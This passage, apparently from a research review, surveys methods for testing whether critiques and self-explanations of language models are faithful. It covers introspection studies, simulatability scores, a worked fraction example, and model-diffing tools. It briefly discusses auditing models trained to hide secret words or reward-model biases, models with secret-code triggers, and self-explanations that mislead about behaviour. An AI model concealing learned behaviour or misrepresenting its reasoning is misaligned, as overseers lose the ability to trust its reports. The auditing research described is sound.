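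The teacher flagged errors without seeing the reference answer, and a larger model with access to that answer checked each flag. A flag counted as valid if it pointed to a new error, a consequence of an earlier error or a repetition of one. Suppose a generator writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 in line 3 and uses 2/5 in line 7. A flag on line 7 is valid, but the error there comes from line 3. A flag on line 3 marks the original error but doesn't show why the generator added the fractions that way.

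When the teacher started from scratch, only 8% of its wrong answers matched the student's wrong answer, compared with half when it took over from the student at the latest point. A critic that read only the teacher's continuation might attribute the error to a gap in the teacher's knowledge rather than to the false steps that came before.

The study also did not count the real errors that the teacher missed, so the 73 to 81% figure measures precision, not recall. If a solution contains ten errors and a critic flags four passages, three of them correctly, its precision is 75% but its recall is 30%. The seven errors it missed could include the one that caused the others.

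A critic's description of a text can easily read like a diagnosis of the model that wrote it, as with the early critic Digital Socrates. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) trained it to comment on the reasoning that other models wrote for multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. It identifies the most significant flaw, gives it one of eight labels and suggests improvements. One suggestion is supposed to address "a likely misconception or confusion underlying the flaw".

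Labels such as "inconsistent answer" and "irrelevant" describe the text. The definition of "misunderstanding" covers only an "apparent misunderstanding" of the question or the answer choices, although the label suggests a state of the model. Gu and colleagues say in a footnote that they make no claims about how language models reason internally.

The labels are still useful for comparing what models write. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B were about equally accurate on the science questions, but when they answered incorrectly, Llama's reasoning contained false information more often. This does not show whether Llama had never learned the facts it needed or had learned them but failed to use them. Asking it for each fact separately would be one way to investigate. Human annotators rated the critiques for quality, but they too saw only text, so their approval could not confirm that a model had the misconception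 a critique suggested.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

A generator might have privileged access, meaning that it can use information about itself that no outside critic has. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised an influential test of this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using the same number of examples. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does on new tasks, it may be using information that the examples do not contain.

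Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. The advantage of predicting oneself disappeared on a task closer to explaining mistakes. When the models had to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o 76.5%. The trained models also failed to beat a simple baseline when predicting properties of their own longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review. This is relevant to critics because they often have to comment on long solutions.

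Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the comparison to models' internals. They ran experiments on a target model, then trained explainer models to describe the results in words. In one task, the explainer predicted how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint such as "Hint: A". Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another task, the explainer predicted what would happen when the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with those from a different input. Qwen scored 64.0% on itself, compared with 54.1% for Llama. Before training, Qwen scored only 8.9% and 5.0% on the two tasks, so developers cannot expect a good explanation from simply asking a generator why it erred.

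The advantage may come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the other model had different training data or inductive biases. A result from Li and colleagues fits this explanation. In a third task, explainers described which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did about as well, with 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format, and 74.1 when the researchers trained the conversion beforehand. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from having to learn the conversion.

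Karvonen and colleagues later used the same two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on a wider range of prompt edits. They trained each model on about 24,000 examples of how edits affected its own behaviour, and on the same number showing how edits affected the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on a broader task.

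In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared explanations from models without special training. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Another model then used each explanation to predict the answer to a similar question. Averaged by model family, a model's own explanations removed 30 to 36% of the predictor's errors. Explanations from a different family's model that had given the same answer removed 28 to 33%.

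| Study and task | Model on itself | Outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, properties of short answers (Llama 3.1 70B) | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues, being swayed by a hint or follow-up (Llama 3.1 70B) | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues, effect of removing a hint (Qwen3-8B) | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Li and colleagues, effect of replacing activations (Qwen3-8B) | 64.0% | 54.1% |
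| Mayne and colleagues, share of a predictor's errors removed (GPT-5 family) | 35.9% | 31.7% |

The results from Mayne and colleagues support both sides. Self-explanations had a significant advantage in all five model families, but explanations from outside models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Those outside models had also given the same answers they were explaining. A critic usually comments on an answer it would have rejected, so it can't draw on having made the same decision.

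Results from other tests are just as mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to infer the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at which a model had written a sentence. The models were no better at inferring their own temperature than other models', according to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

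Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success on such tests shows that models monitor their own states. They re-examined tasks in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, so those tasks did not require access to activations. They also note that a model could predict its own behaviour by simulating its response to the question. A generator could then redo the sum in the same faulty way and correctly predict that it will answer 2/5, without having any information about why.

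A generator's own explanations may nevertheless have the advantage of changing with its behaviour during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how cues in a prompt affected its answers, using labels from its behaviour before this training. They also penalised changes in its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% and 82% of the time on two tests of sycophancy, and 63% of the time on a test of refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. A generator can therefore learn to give explanations that keep up with changes in its behaviour, at least when those changes are small and the question is whether one cue matters.

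## How can an explanation be tested against the generator's behaviour?

Someone who has read a faithful explanation of a model should be able to predict the model's answers better than someone who has not. Researchers call this property simulatability. To measure it, they ask an observer, either a person or another language model, to predict a model's outputs with and without the explanation. The difference is the score:

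gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If an observer correctly predicts 60 of the generator's 100 answers from the questions alone and 75 with the explanations, the gain is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first score avoids crediting the explanations for answers the observer could predict without them.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can raise the observer's accuracy just by stating the answer. An observer who reads "this makes 5/6" will predict that the model answered 5/6, but has learned nothing about how the model adds fractions. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They estimated that about 85% of human explanations leak the answer in a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% in a set of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Good explanations often mention the answer, so Hase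 and colleagues kept the leaking ones. They measured the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gave the two groups equal weight.

Their observer was a small language model, T5-Base. It predicted each output from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. The gain for each group is

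G = (1/n) × Σ (R_both − R_question),

where n is the number of examples in the group, R_both is 1 if the observer is right when it sees the question and the explanation and 0 if it is wrong, and R_question is the same for the question alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score is

LAS = (G_leaking + G_non-leaking) / 2.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. For these 80, the observer predicts 48 outputs correctly from the questions alone and all 80 with the explanations, a gain of 40 points. For the other 20, it predicts 10 correctly from the questions alone but only 8 with the explanations, a gain of −10 points. The plain gain over all 100 examples is 30 points, but the LAS score averages the two groups' gains equally, giving (40 − 10)/2 = 15. This gives more weight to the explanations that did not leak the answer, which lowered the observer's accuracy.

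The difference can be large. On the sentence pairs, one method produced explanations that let the observer predict 93.7% of the model's outputs, but its LAS score was −15.8 points. Human explanations scored 4.3 points on the same task.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations. The ratings did not track the LAS scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A critique that works a sum through to the right result is therefore likely to appeal to readers for a reason unrelated to the generator.

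### Predicting answers to altered questions

Critiques usually contain the right answer to the question they discuss, so an observer's success in predicting the generator's answer to that same question would show little. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead had observers predict a model's answers to related questions, a measure they called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are right.

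They scored an explanation by its precision,

precision = correct predictions / altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that it isn't. On such yes-or-no questions, the precision of GPT-4's explanations was between 81 and 84%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.39).

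Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanations. Mayne and colleagues did, for 18 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each altered question was a real record, such as a patient's, that differed from the original in at most two details. They divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

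If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. The models' explanations of their own answers produced normalised gains of between 11% and 36.5%. This is good evidence that such explanations contain information about behaviour, but most of the observers' errors remained. Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observer models to the wrong prediction.

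In one of these misleading cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by swerving. It did nothing, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle fits the first choice, so only the second choice showed that the explanation was misleading.

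Part of the remaining error comes from chance. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and no explanation can predict which one it will give on a given run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests of faithfulness should not treat a single output as definitive.

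The measured gain also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger judge model. The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. On one type of altered question, the stronger judge was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question could fall below 50% because the judges were allowed to decline to guess. Some of the gain may therefore come from explanations making a judge more willing to guess.

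Making an explanation more fluent seems to help little. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared several ways of telling an observer which part of a text had most influenced a model's answer. Having a language model rewrite this information in fluent prose produced only very small gains, while a fixed template that named the most influential sentence helped substantially more.

An explanation that names an influential part of the input can also be tested by removing that part. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked a model which word in a short text had most influenced its judgement of the text's sentiment. They then removed the word and counted the explanation as faithful if the judgement changed. Only 12.4% of one model's explanations passed. But the test is strict, because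 even removing the most influential word, which the researchers found by removing each word in turn, changed the judgement in only 34.2% of cases. A word can affect how likely a judgement is without changing it, so a test should also measure changes in how often the model gives an answer.

### Forecasting what training will change

These tests compare an explanation with a model whose weights stay the same. A critique used in training has to predict a change in the model, so the test needs two copies of the generator, one frozen before training and one frozen after it. It could proceed as follows:

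1. Before anyone sees the trained copy's answers, the critic turns its critique into predictions. It says which answers will change, what they will change to, and which will stay the same.
2. Another person or model writes a rival explanation of what the generator might learn, and derives predictions from it in the same way.
3. The testers choose questions that were not in the training data, including many on which the two explanations disagree.
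4. Both copies of the generator answer each question several times.
5. An observer predicts the trained copy's answers with the critique, with the rival explanation, and with neither. All three versions of the task include the untrained copy's answers.

Writing the predictions down before the test prevents the critic from fitting its explanation to the results. Comparing the explanation with a rival explanation matters because many explanations predict improvement, so a higher test score would seem to confirm all of them.

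The testers need a rule for deciding when an answer has changed. Karvonen and colleagues measured the effects of editing prompts by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted a behaviour as changed if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as unchanged if it moved by 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between. The same thresholds could apply to the difference between the two copies of a generator.

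Explanations are also harder to test on long answers, because nobody can predict the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. A critique of a long solution should likewise predict something checkable, such as whether the generator will write both fractions over a common denominator.

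A method for finding the side effects of training already follows much of this procedure. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to a model before and after a change. A language model read about 20 pairs of responses and described the difference. A second model was given this description and a response to a new prompt, but not told which copy had written the response, and scored how well it fitted each copy. The researchers kept a description only if the scores separated the two copies better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

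To check the method, they instructed one copy of a model to adopt a known persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. In every run, at least one surviving description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other topics. They then tested the method on models whose weights had changed. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, 108 of 135 descriptions survived on prompts about personality and values. Some described the expected step-by-step reasoning, but others described an increased tendency to reject harm and deception.

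Pope and colleagues' descriptions have an advantage over a critique because the model that writes them is given answers from both the trained and untrained copies, while a critic has to predict the change from the untrained copy alone. Their method could therefore supply a strong rival explanation, if the testers score it on different questions from the ones used to write it.

### Two hundred fraction sums

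In the fraction example, the procedure can show whether the generator learned the general rule that the critique explains or the shortcut, which is the rival explanation.

For a/b + c/d, the critique predicts (ad + cb)/(bd) and the rival predicts (b + d)/(bd). These are equal when a and c are both 1. If either numerator is larger, ad + cb is greater than b + d, so the predictions always differ. The testers therefore choose 100 new sums of two unit fractions and 100 sums in which at least one numerator is above 1. Four of them might look like this, with invented results:

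| Sum | Answer before training | Critique predicts | Shortcut predicts | Answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 2/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 1/4 + 1/5 | 2/9 | 9/20 | 9/20 | 9/20 |
| 2/3 + 1/4 | 3/7 | 11/12 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| 3/4 + 2/5 | 5/9 | 23/20 | 9/20 | 9/20 |

The observer without an explanation knows that the generator has trained on fractions and expects it to answer correctly. Over all 200 sums, the correct predictions might be:

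| Basis for the predictions | 100 unit-fraction sums | 100 other sums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from before training | 1 | 3 | 4 (2%) |
| No explanation | 96 | 9 | 105 (52.5%) |
| The critique | 96 | 9 | 105 (52.5%) |
| The shortcut | 96 | 84 | 180 (90%) |

The generator has clearly changed, since predicting its old answers almost never works. On the unit fractions, the critique and the shortcut both predict the generator's answers very well, with the critique correct 96 times out of 100. On the other sums, the critique is correct only 9 times. Compared with no explanation, the shortcut's normalised gain is (0.90 − 0.525)/(1 − 0.525) = 79%, while the critique's is zero.

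Testing the generator on more sums of unit fractions would not help, because a right answer is equally likely whether it learned the shortcut or the general rule. Other sums can distinguish the two. Suppose a generator with the shortcut gives the shortcut's answer to 84% of these other sums, while a generator with the general rule gives it by accident to 5%. Each time the trained generator gives that answer, the odds that it learned the shortcut rise by a factor of 0.84/0.05, or about 17. If the accidents are independent, two such answers raise the odds by a factor of about 280.

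If the generator had learned the general rule, the critique might correctly predict 96 and 93 answers, or 94.5% of the 200, and the shortcut might correctly predict 98. But the observer without an explanation would also score 94.5%, because expecting right answers leads to the same predictions as the critique. The critique's gain would again be zero, but this time it would have correctly described what the generator had learned.

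Comparing the critique with the rival explanation shows which fits better, and comparing it with no explanation shows whether the observer learned anything new from it. For the critique to produce a gain when training succeeds, the critic would have to predict something less obvious, such as that the generator will still add the numerators together and the denominators together when the fractions appear in a word problem.

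### Teaching another model

Researchers can train a second model on the explanations and see what it learns, instead of asking an observer to predict answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions to predict future ones. Good explanations of those decisions should make the applicant's predictions more accurate, but a remark that the university "received far too many applications" would not help.

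In their test, the model that needs explaining is the teacher, and a pupil model learns to reproduce its outputs. One copy of the pupil sees only the teacher's inputs and outputs, and another also sees explanations during training. Neither sees explanations in the final test, so an explanation cannot score well by giving away the answer there. Its value is

A(pupil trained with explanations, teacher) − A(pupil trained without them, teacher),

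where A is the share of new inputs on which pupil and teacher agree. The pupil learns the teacher's outputs even when they are wrong. If it learned the correct answers instead, the test would measure how well explanations teach the task.

The result also depends on how the pupil uses the explanations. In one experiment, the teachers were people who had marked the passages in film reviews that supported their verdicts. With 600 reviews, a pupil agreed with the human verdicts 75.5% of the time without these explanations. Agreement rose to 81.5% when the researchers trained the pupil to direct its attention to the marked passages, but was 75.2% when they trained it to predict which passages people had marked. The same explanations therefore appeared either helpful or slightly harmful. Pruthi and colleagues recommend testing with several different pupils.

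An explanation could also get a perfect score by listing all the teacher's weights, which a pupil with the same architecture could copy. That would be a complete account of the teacher, but no person could read it. The test therefore allows only forms of explanation that people can understand.

*Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) instead judges explanations by how well a second model performs with their help. A learner classifies images and produces explanations that mark the parts of each image that mattered. The second model, called the critic, then uses these explanations to attempt the same classification task, and its results help to train the learner. This often improved the learner. On handwritten digits with a misleading cue in the training images, its accuracy on images without the cue rose from 63.5% to 79.0%.

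But an explanation can help with classification simply by indicating the right class. On ordinary handwritten digits, a simple classifier that saw only the learner's explanations identified the digit 12.3% of the time after normal training and 99.9% of the time after training with the critic. The explanations had become very informative about the digit, but this does not show that the learner relied on the parts they marked. To test that, Stammer and colleagues removed the marked parts from the images and measured the learner's accuracy. It fell more after training with the critic than after normal training, so the explanations did become more faithful by this measure.

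The fraction example shows how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose one pupil learns to add fractions from the critique and another learns from a description of the shortcut, and both follow their instructions perfectly. With the invented results above, they would score as follows on the 200 sums:

| Pupil learns from | Correct sums | Answers that match the generator's |
|---|---|---|
| The critique | 200 | 105 |
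| The description of the shortcut | 100 | 180 |

A pupil would learn much more arithmetic from the critique, but the description of the shortcut is a better account of the generator. Developers who select explanations by how much a pupil improves will therefore choose the critique.

### What accurate predictions leave open

Two different mechanisms can produce the same answers to every question in a test, and some produce the same answers to every possible question. Suppose a critique includes the instruction to use the smallest common denominator, which turns 1/4 + 1/6 into 3/12 + 2/12 = 5/12. The generator might instead learn to multiply the denominators and simplify at the end, which gives 6/24 + 4/24 = 10/24 = 5/12. Both methods always give the same final answer. Tests that infer the mechanism from the answers assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the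 same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Where it fails, only evidence from inside the generator could distinguish the mechanisms.

Even when two explanations make different predictions, testers may not ask the questions that would reveal the difference. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 descriptions of a difference survived testing. On prompts asking for completions about people and other named subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 did, and these described vaguer and less accurate completions. Someone who used only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

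Observers also bring their own knowledge. If a critique doesn't mention sums with larger numerators, an observer who can add fractions will fill the gap with correct arithmetic and predict 11/12 for 2/3 + 1/4. Chen and colleagues told their observers to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to use ordinary human knowledge for the rest. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs its observer not to assume that the model will answer correctly, and to focus on how the model seems to understand the topic. Such instructions may reduce the problem, but an observer cannot easily set aside what it knows.

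An explanation can also make a knowledgeable observer's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about altered prompts were often wrong. A positive gain with a weak observer may therefore mean only that the explanation is better than the observer's own guesses.

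Vague explanations have an advantage in such tests because they rarely make a claim that could be wrong. "The generator will handle fractions more carefully" is compatible with 11/12, 7/12 and almost any other answer. On some measures, an explanation can even score higher by implying fewer answers. Chen and colleagues' precision score counts only the questions for which an explanation implies an answer, so a critique that makes ten safe predictions about 200 sums can score 100%. They therefore also measured generality, how varied those questions are, and found almost no correlation between the two.

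An explanation can also pass a test by mentioning everything. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) inserted a word into a question and, when this changed the model's answer, counted the explanation as unfaithful if it left out that word. By this measure, 54.8% of the initial explanations were unfaithful, compared with 36.0% after the model revised them using a list of the five words that had received most of its attention. The revised explanations probably include more of the real influences, but an explanation that repeated the whole question would always pass.

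Scoring every question removes much of the benefit of being vague. Where a critique makes no prediction, the observer's guess without an explanation can be scored instead. In the fraction test, a critique that made only ten predictions could then raise the score of 52.5% by at most 5 points, even if all ten were right and the observer's guesses on those questions were all wrong.

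## How can an explanation be tested against the generator's internals?

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between methods that always give the same answer. For example, a generator could add 1/4 and 1/6 by converting them to twelfths, as the critique recommends, or by converting them to 24ths and then simplifying. If the generator gives only the final answer, the two methods differ only in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process the question.

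### Changing a concept inside the model

The simplest test is to find the part of the activations that represents something the critique mentions, change it, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as the best available standard for such tests. Researchers at Anthropic asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then answered "Austin". To check, they suppressed an internal feature for Texas and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would probably not have given that answer.

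The features in that experiment came from a second network, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original model in a more readable form. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so a badly wrong account of its computation would probably have failed the test. The main drawback is that each prompt requires a lot of human work.

The same approach could distinguish between the two ways of adding 1/4 and 1/6. If the generator works in twelfths, its activations should contain a 3, the numerator of 3/12. Changing the 3 to a 5 should change the answer to 5/12 + 2/12 = 7/12. If it works in 24ths, its activations should instead contain a 6, and changing that to an 8 should change the answer to 8/24 + 4/24 = 1/2. However, the generator may not store either numerator in one place, since Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic with many simple heuristics at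 once.

Researchers would have to test the generator both before and after training, because it may have worked in twelfths all along and made its mistakes elsewhere. In that case, it did not learn this method in training. They would also need control changes of the same size, because if removing a representation stops a behaviour, the behaviour may have depended on that representation, or the removal may simply have damaged the model. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments on judges, adding a representation may produce a behaviour that the model normally produces in some other way.

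A probe like the one Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on judges' activations is much easier to use, but it cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the smallest common denominator of each pair of fractions. The generator has to represent the denominators 4 and 6 to answer at all, and a powerful enough probe could learn to compute 12 from them. The probe would then succeed even if the generator used 24 as the common denominator. A simpler probe might respond to something that only correlates with the concept.

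### The activation difference lens

Concept tests can only check ideas that somebody has already had. Model diffing compares a model before and after training to find out what changed, without starting from a critique. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple version called the activation difference lens:

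1. Run the original and the trained model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the trained model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a token, and record which tokens the model now predicts.
4. Add the difference to the trained model's activations while it answers everyday requests, which exaggerates the change. Adding a vector to activations like this is known as steering.

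When researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had come to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. GPT-5 was given the lens results, could send a few prompts to both copies of the model, and then described the purpose of the training. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a grade of 2 required only the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required details, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees.

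| What the investigator had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no lens | 39% | 1% |

The lens usually revealed the subject of the training, but much less often what exactly the model had learned about it.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affected the trained model's predictions. They left its activations unchanged except along the direction of the average difference, where they restored the original model's values:

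h_new = P h_before + (I − P) h_after.

Here P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along that direction, and I − P keeps the rest. If the direction were the first coordinate, and an activation were (1, 4) before training and (3, 5) after it, h_new would be (1, 5). The researchers did this for three base models trained on false facts. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and the effect was much larger than for control directions. The control directions were differences between pairs of real activations, because a random direction would have been too easy a control if the model made no use of it.

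On ordinary text, two of the three base models became better at prediction. This suggests that the lens detects a form of overfitting, in which the model predicts its training subject whatever the input. The traces weakened considerably when the researchers mixed in one unrelated document for every ten training documents. With equal amounts of both, no investigator averaged above 2. After ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, the researchers found few traces or none.

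Training on critiques probably falls in between. CriticOPD uses only mathematics problems, so the lens might well reveal that the generator had trained on mathematics. But each critique concerns a different error, and an average over unrelated web text mostly keeps what the training examples have in common. That could include a general habit, such as expressing doubt, which critiques led the teacher to do in Maniparambil and colleagues' experiments. In the fraction example, the lens might produce the words "fraction" and "denominator", which fit the general rule and the shortcut equally well.

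### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a method that needs only the models' outputs. Before a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it gives each one a score called a logit. For each token v in each context x, Diff Mining computes

Δ(v, x) = logit after training − logit before training.

With the recommended settings, the method picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, then ranks all tokens by how often they were picked. A token picked at 12,000 of the 30,000 positions would rank above one picked at 9,000, even if both remained too improbable for the model to write. The method can therefore find changes that don't appear in the model's answers, although it doesn't examine activations.

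Kocher and colleagues used the same kind of investigator and grading as Minder and colleagues. Diff Mining did better than the activation difference lens at every mixture of training data and unrelated data they tried, from no unrelated data to twice as much unrelated data as training data. They also tried a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had taught it 52 invented biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and had then trained it to hide them. Diff Mining's highest-ranked tokens related to at least a third of these biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth.

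These tokens are easy to interpret for someone who already knows the biases. The bias behind "Kotlin" was that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code, but nobody could infer that from the word alone. An auditor could use the word only as a lead for further tests.

A variant of the method groups tokens whose logits tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, it largely separated baking words from coding words. It also produced a group of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents, so the model had learned the documents' formatting as well as their content.

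The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought out colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought out a bias about writing probabilities as odds. For a generator trained on critiques, it would make sense to use texts that resemble its task. For 2/3 + 1/4, the logits at the start of the answer could show whether training had favoured 11 or 7 as the numerator. But someone has to think of including sums with larger numerators, as in a behavioural test.

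### Training a model to describe its own change

Lists of tokens leave the interpretation to the reader. A verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations or weight changes, writes out an interpretation itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained one by a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made thousands of copies of a model and gave each a different, known change. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits onto any of the copies. With the adapter attached, a copy had to answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The training loss was the average over all copies of

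−log P(correct description | question),

where P is the probability that the copy assigns with the adapter attached. An adapter that has learned a general way of reading weight changes should also work on new copies.

In one experiment, each copy had learned to refer to a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In another experiment, each copy had learned 100 news stories based on the same headline, which the stories never stated, and the adapter had to supply the headline. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average scores for Qwen3-4B were:

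| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked very well for the kind of change it had trained on and was almost useless for the other kind. Goel and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training data, with too little variety. The adapters they trained to report the secret codes failed on all 100 test copies for each of five base models. They tentatively suggest that a model can bring out a hidden behaviour more easily than it can work backwards to its trigger.

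Both failures would matter for critiques. A developer who wanted an adapter to describe how a generator adds fractions might first have to create thousands of generators with known ways of adding them. The general rule and the shortcut also give different answers only when a numerator is larger than 1, so an adapter that outputs "adding fractions" identifies the topic but omits the condition that separates the two methods.

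### Questions about activations

Other verbalisers read a model's activations rather than its weights. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations given in their prompts. The oracles trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about the instructions a model was following, classified texts, and predicted the words just before or after the place the activations came from. None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models.

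The oracles could still recover some of what fine-tuning had put into a model. When models were trained to hide a secret word, the oracles found it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. To make an oracle describe a learned change, the researchers gave it the difference between the activations of the two copies of a model and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" They tested six models trained half on harmful advice and half on ordinary chat. An investigator that read the oracle's answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice. The activation difference lens did equally well.

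An oracle might succeed on easier tasks by recovering the text the model was reading. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then took activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The activations therefore gave the oracles some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

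A question can also suggest its own answer. If a developer asks whether a generator has learned to use common denominators, an oracle may answer yes because that is a sensible thing to learn about fractions.

### From an activation to text and back

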